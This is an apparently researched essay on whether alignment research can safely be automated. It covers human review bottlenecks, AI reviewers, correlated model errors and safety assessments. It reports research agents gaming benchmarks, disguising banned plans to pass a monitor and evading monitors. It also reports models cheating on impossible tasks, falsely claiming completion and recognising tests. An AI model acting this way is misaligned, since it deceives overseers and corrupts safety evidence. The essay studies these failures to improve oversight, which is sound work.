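The definitions that matter for Axiom's theorem take up about 5,600 lines of code. They include the 26 sporadic groups, which don't belong to any of the infinite families. Most of these are not yet in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check. In November 2026, the writer of the Xena post had not met anyone who claimed to have checked Axiom's definitions carefully, and considered the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the definitions were right.

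This is good evidence that no definition describes the wrong group, because the right one would then be missing from the list, and the theorem would probably be false and impossible to prove. But if a definition covered too many groups, the theorem would be easier to prove, and the agents could prove it without anyone noticing the error. Someone should therefore read the definitions, which amount to about one line for every 7,700 in the full proof.

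People also have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem claimed in the paper. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

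Finally, someone has to run the check. When Anthropic asked the same mathematician to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the mathematician's computer ran out of memory. The mathematician would not make any claims about the proof until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Alignment research has the same problem of meaning but no kernel. A program can calculate an honesty score without error, but people still have to decide whether the score measures honesty and whether the result supports the conclusion. They also can't answer some questions by waiting to see what happens. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note that a member of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) alignment team wrote for colleagues, suggests that alignment may lack tasks whose outcomes are safe to observe.

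### Five bottlenecks in human supervision

Adding reviewers helps only if reviewers' time is the bottleneck. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a UK AISI paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, identifies five bottlenecks in human supervision. The table applies each one to a person reviewing agents' research.

| Bottleneck | What it could mean for a reviewer | What is scarce |
|---|---|---|
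| Limited attention and throughput | Can read only so many reports, and may read the last less carefully than the first | Time |
| Expertise-limited verification | Cannot tell whether a result is right, however long they look | Expertise |
| Limited counterfactual reasoning | Struggles to work out what would have happened under other conditions | Mostly expertise, and some time |
| Biased and context-sensitive judgement | Rates an average report highly because the one before it was poor | Neither |
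| Plural and contested values | Disagrees with other reviewers about how a model should behave | Neither |

A second reviewer with the same training doubles the number of reports a team can read but may be no better at judging the difficult ones. The last two bottlenecks, errors in human judgment and disagreements about values, remain even with plenty of expert time. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, cites decades of research showing that irrelevant alternatives change which option people prefer, and that people often stop searching once they find an answer that seems good enough. Experienced reviewers are unlikely to be immune. Disagreements about values are not errors, so a team has to settle them by deciding whose view counts.

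UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* adds two difficulties that are likely to arise with research agents. Reviewers will often be unfamiliar with the code they are reading. They may also see work that is nearly all fine, which makes it hard to stay alert for the rare failure. These documents identify what needs studying but don't measure how much each limit matters.

### Checking a sample

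The simplest way to save reviewers' time is to check a random sample and estimate from it how common faults are. Checking 30 of the 150 methods would take two weeks instead of ten. If 13 of the 150 had a serious fault, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. A clean sample therefore suggests that no more than about a dozen methods have serious faults, assuming the reviewer would recognise one.

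Sampling works badly when faults are rare. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods their agents produced, or 2.4%. At that rate, a run of 150 methods would include about four that cheated, and a sample of 30 would miss all four about 40% of the time.

Checking a sample is more valuable when many results depend on what is being checked. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its raw examples and 25 of a model's responses to it. The benchmarks they selected averaged about 200 test examples. If 5% of those were scored wrongly, a sample of 25 would include at least one mistake about three quarters of the time. The check can miss scoring errors, but it takes only a few hours, and any error it catches would have affected the evaluation of every method tested on the benchmark.

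A reviewer checking a sample of reports can also miss faults through inattention. To measure this, a team could add a few reports with planted faults to the sample and count how many of those faults the reviewer finds. If the reviewer missed half of them, finding no faults in the other reports would be much weaker evidence that the work is sound.

### Repeating the experiment

Independent replication uses computing time instead of reviewers' time, so it is attractive when experiments need little computing time. It is good at removing the effect of luck. In 26 of the 39 confirmed cases of cheating, agents re-ran the same model in the hope of a higher score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model." One of these re-runs reached the top three on its leaderboard, which no other kind of cheating did. If the team retrained each leading method several times from new random starts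 and ranked it by its average score, a single lucky run would no longer help much.

Replication fails when the repeats share a flaw. For example, Chen and colleagues checked whether a method had damaged a model's general abilities. Each test had a few hundred questions, so the check could miss any fall smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The winning methods for all ten failures passed, but all ten made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

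Any one of those falls could have been chance, but all ten together almost certainly weren't. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but can't certify that abilities are unchanged. An eleventh method would have passed the same check without providing any more reassurance. A reviewer can compare the ten scores side by side in a few minutes and see a loss of ability that wasn't visible when each method was checked separately.

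### Reports fixed before the results

An agent that writes its report after seeing the score can invent a reason for whatever happened. A reviewer then has to work out which explanations came before the score, which is slow and sometimes impossible. In the same study, the system locked each agent's account of its method and reasoning before training began, then published it word for word with the result. Approval covered only the exact code the monitor had read, so an agent that edited its code had to apply again.

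With this rule, a reviewer can read a short report and know that the agent didn't adjust its reasoning to fit the score. But Chen and colleagues did not compare runs with and without fixed reports, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

A fixed report also can't prevent selection. Even if all 150 reports were honest, the highest score would still be partly due to luck. An agent can write a misleading report before the experiment as easily as after it. In 8 of the 39 cases, the agent tried to disguise a banned plan so that the reviewing model would approve it. In 10, it created training data that copied a benchmark's format while trying to avoid the monitor. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating.

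### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can read every record when there are too many for a person to read. After each run, a monitor read every agent's full record, including its reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reread each suspicious one to check whether the agent had cheated. People could then concentrate on the 39 confirmed cases instead of all 1,601 records.

The 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that the monitors caught. The agents also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the reviewing model may have shared their blind spots. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and warn that a more reward-seeking agent could manipulate its evaluations or report only its best runs.

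A team can instead have AI help a human reviewer. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested this on 3,957 questions, many of them close to real oversight work, such as spotting a lie in a conversation or a dangerous step in a robot's plan. They collected judgements from 416 paid online workers and took the most common answer from about three people on each question. Some people worked alone, while others saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short justification. A third group worked with Gemini, which split the question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about.

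| People's accuracy | Alone | With suggested answers | With the question split up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 36–37% | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Detailed robot plans that were unsafe | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people with help corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. They did better on questions the AI got right, which offset the loss in the overall figure. An organisation that measured only overall accuracy could conclude that splitting up the questions had slightly improved its oversight.

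The groups took part in separate studies, and Shi and colleagues could not establish that people were randomly assigned to them, so differences between the people may explain some of the gap. The participants were also online workers rather than alignment researchers. But the same pattern appeared with two kinds of help from two different models. Offering alternatives did little to prevent it. On a lie-detection test, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time.

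AI help may work better if the AI supplies evidence without a conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but not the model's verdict. An AI reviewer on the honesty project could list the ten transcripts that fit the agent's claim least well, without a verdict on the claim.

The results also give a reason to keep people involved even when they are no more accurate than the AI. People's errors overlapped less with a model's errors (a correlation of 0.41) than Sonnet's did with Gemini's (0.60). A second model is cheaper than a person but more likely to miss whatever the first one missed.

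### Splitting a claim into parts

A long argument is easier to check if someone can divide it into short steps. This works extremely well in mathematics, because a proof is valid if every step is valid. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes FormaTheoria, a system that researchers at Tsinghua University and Warwick University developed to prove parts of the same classification. One of its theorems rests on a network of 30,298 statements, and the longest chain is 458 steps deep. If people checked that chain and each step had a 99.9% chance of being right, the whole chain would have only a 63% chance of being right, whereas the length of the chain hardly matters when a kernel checks it.

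Outside mathematics, the parts may be as hard to judge as the whole. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a safety assessment that relies on an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model. Experts may also disagree about how relevant that experiment is to whether the next AI agent is scheming, and a wrong answer could invalidate the assessment. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the original question, but Bowkis and colleagues say nobody yet knows how often that is true in alignment research.

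Splitting a question into parts can also leave out what the question was meant to find out. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Xu and colleagues (2026) in which splitting helped people with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The parts covered what a conversation was about, but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. In Shi's own experiment, the AI was supposed to leave the parts it was unsure about to people, but on a test of cultural knowledge it answered 96% of the parts. People therefore mostly reviewed the AI's answers instead of supplying missing ones. Even when people judge every part correctly, they can combine the parts wrongly if the errors in the evidence are related.

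### Deciding what to leave unchecked

None of these methods removes the bottleneck, so someone has to choose what to check, how deeply, and what to leave unchecked and unused. Even a careful reviewer can lack this skill. Someone who examines each report thoroughly in the order it arrives may run out of time before reaching the one that matters.

In Shi and colleagues' study, Sonnet answered 65.3% of the questions correctly. People working alone were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all the questions, and the reverse was true on another 15.5%. Replacing all of Sonnet's answers with people's would therefore lower accuracy by 2.8 points, while replacing only the wrong ones would raise it to 78%.

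They tried many automatic ways to make that choice, mostly based on how confident the model or the person was. Across 260 combinations of test, confidence measure and human group, even the best rule for each was on average 0.3 points less accurate than using the better of the two sources. Confidence is a weak guide because, when one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, Sonnet had stated more confidence in the right one only about 73% of the time. If a team sends people only the results its AI reviewer is unsure about, those people will never see the reviewer's confident mistakes.

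The team would do better to start with how it plans to use a result, because a false result that nobody uses does little harm. It can then consider how many other results depend on the same thing. A fault in the honesty project's scoring model could affect all 150 methods, much as a wrong definition could undermine all 43.1 million lines of Axiom's proof.

Deeper checks find more of the faults in each method but leave time to check fewer methods. Suppose a two-hour check finds 90% of faults, a half-hour check finds 50%, and one method in ten is faulty. In ten hours, a reviewer could expect to find 0.45 faults with five deep checks, or one fault with 20 quick checks. Quick checks are better for learning how common faults are. A method that the team wants to apply to a model intended for release needs the deep check, because the team cares about that one result rather than the average.

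With 30 hours for the 150 methods, a reviewer might spend them like this:

| What to check | Hours |
|---|---|
| The scoring model and the test data that all the methods share | 10 |
| The five methods the team might use, at two hours each | 10 |
| Twelve others chosen at random, at half an hour each | 6 |
| Results that AI reviewers flagged or disagreed about | 4 |

Nobody has tested this plan, and the right split depends on the project. FormaTheoria follows a simpler rule. It pauses and passes anything doubtful to a person. That works for a project with a kernel that catches errors nobody doubted, but an alignment team also needs the random checks.

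The plan leaves about 130 methods unchecked, and keeping them unused is hard. In Chen's study, agents posted each result to a shared forum and built on one another's work, so unchecked results influenced the next experiment within hours. When the researchers removed the forum in a test on sycophancy, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 23.3%. The researchers did only one run with the forum and one without, so the difference may be partly chance, but isolating unchecked work probably slows agents down. A team could let agents borrow ideas from unchecked results but label those results clearly and keep them out of any report used to decide whether to release a model.

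## Judging from many AI-produced studies whether a model is safe

Suppose the honesty agents have worked for a year and produced 200 studies. People have checked the most important ones, and nearly all the results suggest that the company's next model is honest. The company still has to decide whether to release it.

To do that, it needs an overall safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues define this as an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). The assessment can be a formal report, a collection of test results or one person's judgement. It should be calibrated, so that about 99 in 100 models rated 99% likely to be safe are safe. If the model will do alignment research, the assessment also has to cover whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the model after it, so a mistake about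 one model can carry over to the next.

A reviewer weighing 200 studies has to check whether each study's conclusion follows from its data. The reviewer also has to ask which studies could be wrong for the same reason, because it is possible to find no mistake in any of the 200 and still reach the wrong verdict.

### Five tests with a shared flaw

Suppose a company runs five tests on its model, and each test misses an unsafe model 20% of the time. If the tests fail independently, all five will miss an unsafe model in about 0.03% of cases (0.2⁵).

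Suppose five tests each miss 20% of unsafe models, and there is a 10% chance of a flaw that makes all five miss. For example, an unsafe model might recognise tests and behave well during them. The flaw then causes half of each test's misses, and all five tests miss together in about 10% of cases, roughly 300 times as often as if their misses were independent.

| Number of tests | All miss an unsafe model, if independent | All miss it, with a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
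|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

After the third test, more tests of the same kind add almost nothing. One test without the flaw would help much more. If it also missed 20% of unsafe models, it would cut the share of unsafe models that every test misses from 10% to 2%.

Suppose the team began with a 20% suspicion that the model was unsafe, and that a safe model always passes. After five passes, the team will put the risk at about 1 in 12,500 if it treats the tests as independent, but at about 1 in 41 if it allows for the shared flaw.

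Bowkis and colleagues point out that comparing tests in pairs isn't enough to rule out dependence among them. Suppose three tests each miss an unsafe model half the time, and any two of them both miss it a quarter of the time, just as independent tests would. All three could still miss it together a quarter of the time, twice the rate for independent tests.

### How a company could be wrong in good faith

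Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could lead a company to release a dangerous model even if everyone involved, including the agents, was trying to do good work. They leave aside the case where nobody finds a way to align the next model, because the company would then at least know that it had failed.

Some evidence supports the no-sabotage assumption. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed cases. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now old. A flaw shared across the tests could also undermine a clean result like this one.

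Researchers have to rely on proxies for a model's safety, such as honesty tests, readings of the model's internal activity, and other models that they have deliberately made misaligned. They then have to judge how much these proxies reveal about the model they want to release. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to get some of these judgements systematically wrong, as nineteenth-century physicists did when they widely accepted that light travelled through an "aether".

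The evidence from these proxies is also correlated, because agents share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and studies share methods and assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of why AI assistants behave as they do, all ten could be wrong.

These links can also change suddenly. Many studies might depend on the assumption that a model can't manipulate its own training. If the next model learns to, all those studies will become unreliable at once, even though nobody has made a new mistake.

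Human research has these problems too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that errors in agents' research will be harder to see:

| Reason | Why reviewers could miss more errors |
|---|---|
| Optimisation pressure | Training on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they don't |
| Alien mistakes | Agents go wrong in ways people wouldn't, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test's purpose to the model |
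| More correlated research | Agents with the same weights, data and training tend to make the same errors |
| Research volume | A larger body of studies contains more connections to trace |
| Arguments people can't evaluate | A safety argument for a very capable model may use concepts that no reviewer understands |

The last premise is that there is no safe way to learn from a wrong verdict. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, a misaligned model could be in use before anyone discovers the mistake. By contrast, physicists eventually abandoned the aether after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity, and the delay did little harm.

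*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but may kill them. An experiment in a petri dish is safe, but may not predict what happens in a patient. Developers who want an AI to make money have options in between, such as letting it trade with imaginary money and then with a real account. Alignment researchers may have no equivalent for a model that could cause a catastrophe.

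This premise doesn't apply to most of today's failures. When Claude took unintended actions on real websites, Anthropic could investigate and change its practices because the effects it found were minimal. Companies can learn from such errors as long as the errors remain survivable.

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to make these difficult judgements reliably the first time. Training them on human approval won't be enough if people approve of the wrong answers.

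### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Experiments support the claim about correlation, at least for simple questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, and that the correlation is stronger when the models are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. Better models make fewer mistakes, but when two of them are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer.

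Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models from five families judge whether claims were true. They measured false agreement, which occurs when two models accept the same false claim. It depends on how often each model accepts false claims (*p*₁ and *p*₂) and on the correlation between their errors (ρ):

false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

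Suppose one AI reviewer accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both will accept 0.5% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both will accept about 2.5%. The maximum is 5%, which occurs if the weaker reviewer makes every mistake the better one makes.

Choosing reviewers from different model families did little to reduce false agreement when Gorbett and colleagues tested it, using two ways of reading a model's judgement from its internal activity. With the first, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 and false agreement from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second, the correlation also fell, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across all pairs of models, false agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A team choosing a second AI reviewer should therefore probably care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

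Adding many reviewers may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues cite Kohli (2026), who found that a panel of nine leading AI judges provides only about as much independent information as two votes.

They also offer a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models both say that 61 is smaller than 72 and, when asked separately, that 61 is larger than 72, they must share an error. An alignment team could similarly ask two AI reviewers whether a model lied in a transcript and, in a new session, whether it didn't. But if both reviewers are wrong both times, their answers will be consistent and the check will miss the error.

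These experiments used short factual claims, and errors in research may be more or less correlated than errors about such claims. However, there is direct evidence that research agents tend to choose the same methods. In the ten-failure study by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Two hundred studies by agents like these could therefore be variations on a few ideas.

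In the weak-to-strong experiment, Anthropic gave each agent a different starting point, which added variety to the search. The results still weren't independent, because the agents all ran on the same model and read one another's findings.

There is less evidence that agents' errors are harder to spot than people's. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks 29% of the time. But researchers caught this behaviour, so the figures don't show that reviewers would miss an agent's errors more often than a person's.

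### Judging the researcher as well as the research

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, takes the evaluation problem seriously but is more optimistic about solving it. Carlsmith aims for an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, not a superintelligence. People would then use that AI to help with the harder problems.

People could evaluate an AI's research by examining the research itself (output-focused evaluation) or by examining what produced it (process-focused evaluation). A reader who can't follow a string theory textbook can still consider the reputations of the professors who wrote it and whether other physicists reviewed it. Detectives combine the two methods when they believe a suspect's detailed alibi partly because they doubt that the suspect could have invented it.

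For AI agents, process-focused evaluation means studying how they behave on work people can check to predict how they will behave on work people can't. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3. They could train an agent on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it did well, they would have some reason to trust it on level 3. Tools that reveal an agent's reasoning or motives could provide further evidence.

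If this worked, a company could rely on studies that nobody there fully understood. But Bowkis and colleagues object that people can't confirm that good performance has carried over to a task they can't grade. Someone would have to understand generalisation well enough to predict it.

Geoffrey Irving, who wrote the paper with Bowkis, gave a cautionary example in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. In about 2022, Irving worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind model that had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Irving accepts that newer models may generalise better, but thinks companies rely on this too much. Their evidence comes mostly from models below human level, and Irving thinks models could change suddenly as they pass that level.

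Carlsmith also argues that people are better at evaluating some kinds of research than others. Research is easiest to evaluate when the result is a number that goes up or down. In ordinary science, people have to interpret experiments, but they have a good record of eventually agreeing on the results. They do much worse with conceptual research, such as philosophy and forecasting the distant future, where they mostly think and argue without being able to observe the answer.

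Many alignment experiments resemble ordinary science, so Carlsmith expects that people can evaluate and automate them. A safety assessment is at least partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an estimate of risk. But automated experiments could improve the methods for this. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who don't notice them, and test which kinds of AI assistance help those people spot the mistakes. They could also keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce the results.

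In an early experiment of this kind, Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, had people debate the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Irving recalls that one winning strategy was to make a complicated false argument whose flaw neither debater could find. The honest debater could only say that something seemed wrong, and the dishonest one could reply that a real flaw would be easy to point out. Irving says there is still no good solution to this problem.

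That result supports Carlsmith's view that experiments can expose a weakness in an evaluation method before anyone depends on it, but it also shows that finding a weakness doesn't guarantee a fix. Carlsmith acknowledges that the stakes are higher in safety assessments than in research on AI capabilities. If a reviewing method fails in capabilities research, the company may waste a training run and try again, but if it fails in a safety assessment, there may be no second attempt.

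### Replication and measurable failures

Having models replicate their most interesting findings, as Leike suggests in *Alignment is not solved*, wouldn't remove a shared flaw. In the five-test example, replication by the same model is like repeating a test, which leaves the 10% unchanged.

Leike agreed with a reader that correlated errors were a worry, but expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, so they could adjust the agents' instructions to avoid such errors. That should work for errors people notice, but Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with errors people miss. Leike also concedes that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on training models to do hard fuzzy tasks.

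Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise tests, is a better answer because it tested a possible shared flaw directly. According to Leike, Anthropic found a set of training data that made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests, and removed that data. The final model was less aware of tests and also less misaligned. If awareness had been hiding a lot of bad behaviour, the final model should have looked worse. Other training changes could also have improved its behaviour, so the result isn't conclusive, but it strengthened the team's assessment more than another similar test would have.

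Chen and colleagues reply more directly to Bowkis and colleagues. They call their own work "comparatively safe to automate" because benchmarks chosen in advance, rather than open-ended human judgement, determine whether a method works. This is a fair point about the search for methods, since an agent can't raise its score just by writing a persuasive report.

But people still have to judge what a better score means for a model in use. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and that they didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Anthropic adds in its summary of the study that the ten failures were narrow and that the methods may have damaged abilities nobody measured.

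In the trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, the agent searched for training data that improved the model's score on the Petri audit, and the final alignment score of 65% came from the same audit. The score may reflect a real improvement, but it is weaker evidence of safety than the same score on an audit the agent hadn't used in its search. "Safe to automate" may therefore be right about finding fixes for known failures, but its conclusion doesn't extend to deciding whether a model is safe.

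### Where laboratories are a poor guide

Much of what scientists have learned from self-driving laboratories applies to individual alignment experiments. Carlsmith thinks alignment researchers have some advantages over other scientists, since they can examine the inside of a model and repeat experiments at the speed of a computer. The comparison is weaker when the team has to judge from many studies whether a model is safe.

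One difference is that other people can remake a compound and measure it. When chemists doubted the A-Lab's results, they could re-analyse its data, and any well-equipped laboratory could have heated the same powders again. Outsiders with access to an AI model can repeat tests on it too, but the safety verdict is about how the model will behave once it has real opportunities to cause harm, and nobody can safely test that in advance. A model may also behave differently because it has recognised a test, which a compound can't do.

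The systems also differ in how they learn. A laboratory optimiser learns from measurements, not from reviewers' approval. Its errors occur wherever the data or the model of the data is misleading, whether or not a reviewer would notice them. For example, any crystallographer could have checked for the missing peak in the A-Lab's magnesium nickel oxide. Developers train language models partly on human approval, so the models' remaining errors may be concentrated where reviewers don't look.

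This second difference is disappearing as laboratories adopt language-model agents such as HERA and Kosmos. Scientists who use these agents will face some of the same hidden errors, although they can still measure the material.

Fields where experiments are harder may offer a more useful comparison. Carlsmith mentions economists, who often can't run controlled experiments, and neuroscientists, who have limited access to the brain. Their experience of drawing conclusions from indirect evidence is closer to what a safety assessment requires than a chemist's experience of optimising a reaction.

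### Finding what the studies have in common

Someone who is good at weighing evidence starts by looking for shared assumptions. For the honesty project, the team could list its main studies and mark what each one depends on:

| Study | Uses the same scoring model | Assumes the model doesn't recognise tests | Assumes small models predict large ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting mistakes in code | Yes | Yes | No |
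| Simulated conversations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Honesty under pressure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transcripts read by people | No | Yes | No |
| Readings of internal activity | No | Perhaps | Yes |

Each row shows how a single study could fail, and each column shows which studies could fail for the same reason. The most serious concern is that the model may recognise when it is being tested, because this could affect all five studies. Errors by the scoring model could affect three studies, and the other two provide a partial check on them.

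Bowkis and colleagues suggest that Bayesian belief networks, which some safety engineers use, could help with this. A network represents each assumption and result as a point and links the ones that depend on each other. If the team becomes less confident in an assumption, the network lowers the confidence assigned to every result linked to it. But the network includes only the assumptions that somebody thought to add.

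A team could reduce the number of links by relying on a few key papers, but then it would have to trust whoever chose them. Bowkis and colleagues propose an alternative called compactification, in which an agent produces a small number of new studies that capture the findings of a large body of research. A second agent sees only the new studies and tries to predict the conclusions of the originals, and the score depends on how accurate its predictions are. People would have much less to read. However, the score measures agreement with the original research, so a mistake that runs through all of it would probably carry over into the new studies.

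Once the team has found a shared assumption, it should look for evidence that doesn't depend on that assumption. In the honesty project, a sixth conversation test would help little. The team could instead look at how the model behaves in ordinary company work, which the model may be less likely to take for a test, or ask an outside group to design a test with different methods, without seeing the earlier results.

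Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving co-founded in 2026, plans to seek independent evidence by combining theory with experiments, since experiments can expose bad assumptions in a proof and proofs can cover situations nobody has tested. The group also plans to have models check their work against models from other families. Going by Gorbett's results, this may help less than the group hopes. Resolution is raising $100–150 million for its approach, so it has an interest in promoting it. But its founders say their proofs will cover only simplified cases, and they aren't confident automated alignment research will work in time.

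The team should also state, before the results arrive, what would change its verdict. In the five-test example, it put the risk at 1 in 41 because there was only a 10% chance that an unsafe model could recognise all the tests. If it then learned that an unsafe model could do so, the five passes would no longer be evidence of safety, and its estimate would return to the original 20%. A team that had written this down would find it harder to dismiss the discovery. If no possible result would change the verdict, further studies can't be evidence for it.

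A team could also respond by trusting all AI-produced research less. That would reduce overconfidence, but it would waste much of the good work, and the team would still not know which studies were likely to fail together.

There is little evidence about how well people can do any of this. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a proposal to give safety researchers faulty AI outputs without telling them and see whether they notice, though its author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar exercise in which one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team would try to find them with an agent's help. They also suggest using research projects that are finished, so that the organisers already know the right answer, but too recent to be in a model's training data.

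## Losing the skills that oversight needs

Suppose the honesty team's best reviewer spent five years writing training code, reading transcripts and working out why experiments had failed. Agents now do most of that work. In two years, the reviewer may be worse at spotting faulty results, and a colleague who joins next month may never have learned how. This may not matter if, by then, a program can catch the same faults more reliably.

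The reviewer may need only practice, while the new colleague needs training from the beginning. Teaching either of them an obsolete skill would waste time. Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work that taught it. Some definitions are narrower. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey of clinicians, counts only the decline of skills people already had, which would include the reviewer but not the new colleague.

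### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problem in industrial plants, where operators had gone from running a process to watching a computer run it. Applied to research, the argument has four premises:

1. Oversight needs certain skills.
2. People learn and keep those skills by doing the work.
3. Automation removes that work.
4. Nothing else teaches the skills.

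If all four premises are true, people get worse at oversight as machines take over more of the work. Bainbridge did not assert the fourth premise, and recommended simulators for operators who could no longer practise on the plant.

An experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has only watched the plant for years may control it like a beginner. The operator will also have to take over when something has gone wrong, when the job takes more skill than usual.

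Knowledge of how the plant behaves is also at risk. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they develop this kind only by using it and seeing whether it works. Classroom teaching without practical exercises doesn't help much, because students have nothing to connect it to. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that many automated plants depended on the skills of the former manual operators who monitored them, and that later generations would not have those skills. Many people who now supervise research agents are in a similar position to those operators, because they learned to do research before agents could do it for them.

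Automation also takes away the chance to learn what a process is doing before having to control it. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly from a computer can't prepare this way. In alignment research, a supervisor called in when a run of 1,000 agents has paused would have the same difficulty, however skilled they were. More training wouldn't fix this, but good records and enough time to read them would help.

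### Which skills an overseer needs

Laboratory scientists have much tacit knowledge, which is know-how gained through practice that they can't fully put into words. Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, give the examples of knowing how a pipette feels when something is off, how materials and instruments behave unexpectedly, and when to question an automated result. They expect experienced scientists to keep drawing on this knowledge for a while, but fear that young scientists in self-driving laboratories won't acquire it.

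This opinion piece by researchers in sociology and law doesn't measure any loss of skill. It claims that people and AI do better together, and contrasts the A-Lab with a supposedly separate success by Szymanski and colleagues. They were the A-Lab's own team, so the example doesn't independently support the claim.

People who build self-driving laboratories put less emphasis on manual work. Canty and colleagues divide the workforce into developers, technicians and users. Developers need to know the pitfalls of laboratory techniques, and technicians need some experience of physical experiments. But users, who choose hypotheses and oversee the learning process, could have purely computational expertise. Users would still have to practise overseeing. Canty and colleagues want teaching materials that show the situations a user may face and how to resolve them.

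Maffettone, Friederich and colleagues (2023) write in *What is missing in autonomous discovery* that there is "no substitute" for hands-on experience with automated laboratories. Their list of what newcomers should know includes statistics, programming and laboratory automation, but not doing experiments by hand. Like Canty and colleagues, they work in the field and offer their views without measurements.

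The faults described earlier suggest that both groups are partly right. At Argonne, researchers found leaking and dissolving plates by looking at them, and Leeman and colleagues knew which metals tend to mix in a crystal. An overseer needs to know that such things happen and how they affect the data. Knowing the feel of a pipette is less useful once a robot is holding it, because trouble is then more likely to show up as an odd volume in a log. Someone might learn to recognise that sign without years of pipetting, though nobody in these papers tested this.

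Some skills become unnecessary. When a computer checks a proof in Lean, people no longer have to check each step, but they still have to understand the definitions. Programmers once managed a computer's memory by hand, and most now leave it to their programming language. A team can safely lose a skill if something else reliably catches the errors it would have caught, or if those errors do little harm. Alignment researchers could probably stop formatting charts by hand, but they still need to learn how a scoring model misreads a transcript, because no program reliably catches those misreadings.

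### Experienced doctors after using AI

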